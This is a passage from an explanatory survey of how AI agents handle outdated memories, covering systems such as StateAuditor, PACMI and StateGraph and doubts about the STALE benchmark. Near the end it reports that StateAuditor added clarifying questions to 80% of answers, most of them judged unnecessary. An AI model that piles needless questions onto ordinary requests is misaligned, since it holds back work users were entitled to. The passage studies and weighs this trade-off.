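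StateAuditor therefore also works in the opposite direction, listing the facts that have changed and checking whether the draft fits the current value of each. With both checks, the score rose to 68.6%. In a further step, a model proposes specific changes and quotes the evidence for the old and new values, and a program confirms that the quotations exist and that the newer one is later. This raised the score to 73.6%, with 80.5% and 75.5% on the silent tasks. The program can't confirm that the new fact replaces the old one. The further step brought no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

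A weak checker can reduce accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini acted as the checker, accuracy on ordinary questions about updated facts fell from 81.6% to 57.9%.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the spreading changes to a team of five agents. One agent leaves while the other four keep working, then returns with memories that may no longer hold. The TRACE system searches for events during the absence that could undermine each memory, and admits only the memories that survive this check.

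| Model | Method | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | All | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Search only | All | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Search and StateAuditor | All | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | TRACE | Spreading changes | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | TRACE | Spreading changes | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | TRACE | Spreading changes | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | CUPMEM | Small subset of spreading changes | 80.6% |

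The same method scored from 52% to 89% depending on the model. Much of CUPMEM's poor performance on silent tasks also seems due to GPT-4o-mini, because with Qwen3.5-122B it completed 75% of them correctly, though it used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE. On the same subset, TRACE's score with Qwen fell from 73.3% for the shortest absences to 43.3% for the longest.

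The rows differ in their prompts, judges and selection of scenarios, so small gaps between them mean little. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) include STALE in a wider set of memory tests and warn for the same reason that their scores can't be compared with published ones. The table includes none of today's strongest models, which may notice more of these changes unaided.

### Following recorded dependencies

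CUPMEM uses commonsense knowledge to estimate which memories a change might affect. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead follows recorded links between memories. Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes that the hotel suits a trip and decides to recommend it. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the original memory *superseded*, the conclusion *needs verification* and the decision *historical only*. Memories that don't depend on the hotel stay *active*. PACMI keeps the text of every entry, so the agent can still explain what it believed earlier.

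On 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative and 80% for a method modelled on CUPMEM. Nearly all of its lead came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, because PACMI has a separate step that checks each question's assumptions. Without this step, it got only half of those questions right. Without spreading changes along links, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, and the model received up to five entries at once, so it usually had the new evidence anyway.

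The researchers also supplied the links, which a working agent would have to find for itself. PACMI downgrades everything that depends on a changed fact, even if something else still supports it. If a second hotel has rooms, the conclusion that the trip is possible should stand. A simple cascade of revocations makes the same mistake when it cuts off an agent that has a second, independent grant. PACMI's benchmark can't reveal this error, because every memory in it that is linked to a changed fact is out of date.

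StateGraph, a later system with the same first author, addresses both problems (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*). It tests each possible link between two facts by using a model to judge whether the second would still hold if the first failed and nothing else changed. It also searches for other support before marking a memory stale. In 50 test cases, it wrongly invalidated memories at a rate of 5.2%. The rate rose to 25.0% when it marked every linked memory stale, and to 21.0% when it skipped only the search for other support.

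Finding the links was harder. StateGraph's first search found only 62.5% of the real dependencies, and when a link is missing, the agent keeps using a conclusion after its basis no longer holds. StateGraph scored 52.0% on STALE, practically the same as a rebuilt CUPMEM at 51.7%. An agent could avoid some of this guesswork by saving each plan together with the facts it was based on.

### Doubts about the benchmark

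The people in STALE are invented, and the filler conversations come from another dataset. Someone with a real broken leg would probably also mention crutches, physiotherapy or lifts from a colleague, which would make the change easier to notice. Real histories also contain gradual changes, reversals and conflicting clues. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario tests only a single change.

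Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 answers, wrongly passing two and wrongly failing eight. Seven of those eight were on silent tasks, so the true scores on those tasks may be somewhat higher. The top-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions and a smaller model from the same family graded the answers. The grading seems fairly robust, though, since StateAuditor scored 73.6% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 73.8% with Flash-Lite.

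The expected answers are more debatable. A user who finds a scorpion in a boot may be on holiday, and an assistant would be overconfident if it assumed, without saying so, that they now live in the desert. Under the grading rules, an answer to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old fact *may* no longer hold, but an answer to a silent task must follow the new situation and fails if it is too generic or vague. An assistant that replied "Are you still in Portland?" could therefore fail a silent task, even though that might be the most useful reply. Some low scores on silent tasks may reflect reasonable caution.

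### When "unknown" is the right thing to store

Suppose an agent remembers that a user cycles to work, and the user then mentions having a broken leg. The agent can infer that the user isn't cycling, but not how the user now gets to work. If it stored "takes the bus", later sessions would treat that guess as something the user had said. If it stored nothing, they would keep using the cycling memory. The agent can avoid both errors by storing the user's current way of getting to work as "unknown".

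*StateFuse* (2026) provides some evidence for showing agents when their records conflict. In its simulation, where agents could verify a fact before acting, those whose memory showed the conflict always succeeded after verification. Those whose memory kept only the latest value succeeded 60% of the time, and 40% of their actions were confidently wrong. On 282 benchmark questions about conflicting facts, both kinds of memory led to 97.5% correct answers, so the benefit came from knowing when to hold back.

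An agent that raises every doubt can annoy users with unnecessary questions. When StateAuditor can't determine a relevant fact from memory, it answers and then asks the user to confirm. In a test on examples without any conflict, it rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add such questions. Three judge models rated between 56% and 94% of the added questions unnecessary. With the questions turned off, the system rewrote only 3% of the answers, and its STALE score fell only from 73.6% to 72.3%. Sun and He recommend that setting where unnecessary questions would cause problems.

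That makes sense for weekend ideas but not for payments. An agent should ask when its action depends on the uncertain fact and a mistake would do more harm than the interruption. The assistant can suggest a taxi to tomorrow's meeting without asking, because a taxi suits the user whether or not their leg is broken. A mistake by the shop's refund agent would be more serious, so it should stop and ask the owner when it reads the staff message about the accounts team. It should also store its permission as unknown, because a later session might retrieve the permission without the message that cast doubt on it.

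An "unknown" label can also go stale. The agent should store what raised the doubt, when it arose, what would settle it and a date to check again. If a leg injury made a user's commute "unknown" in March, the commute may be back to normal by August. Without a date to check again, the agent might avoid suggesting the bicycle for years.
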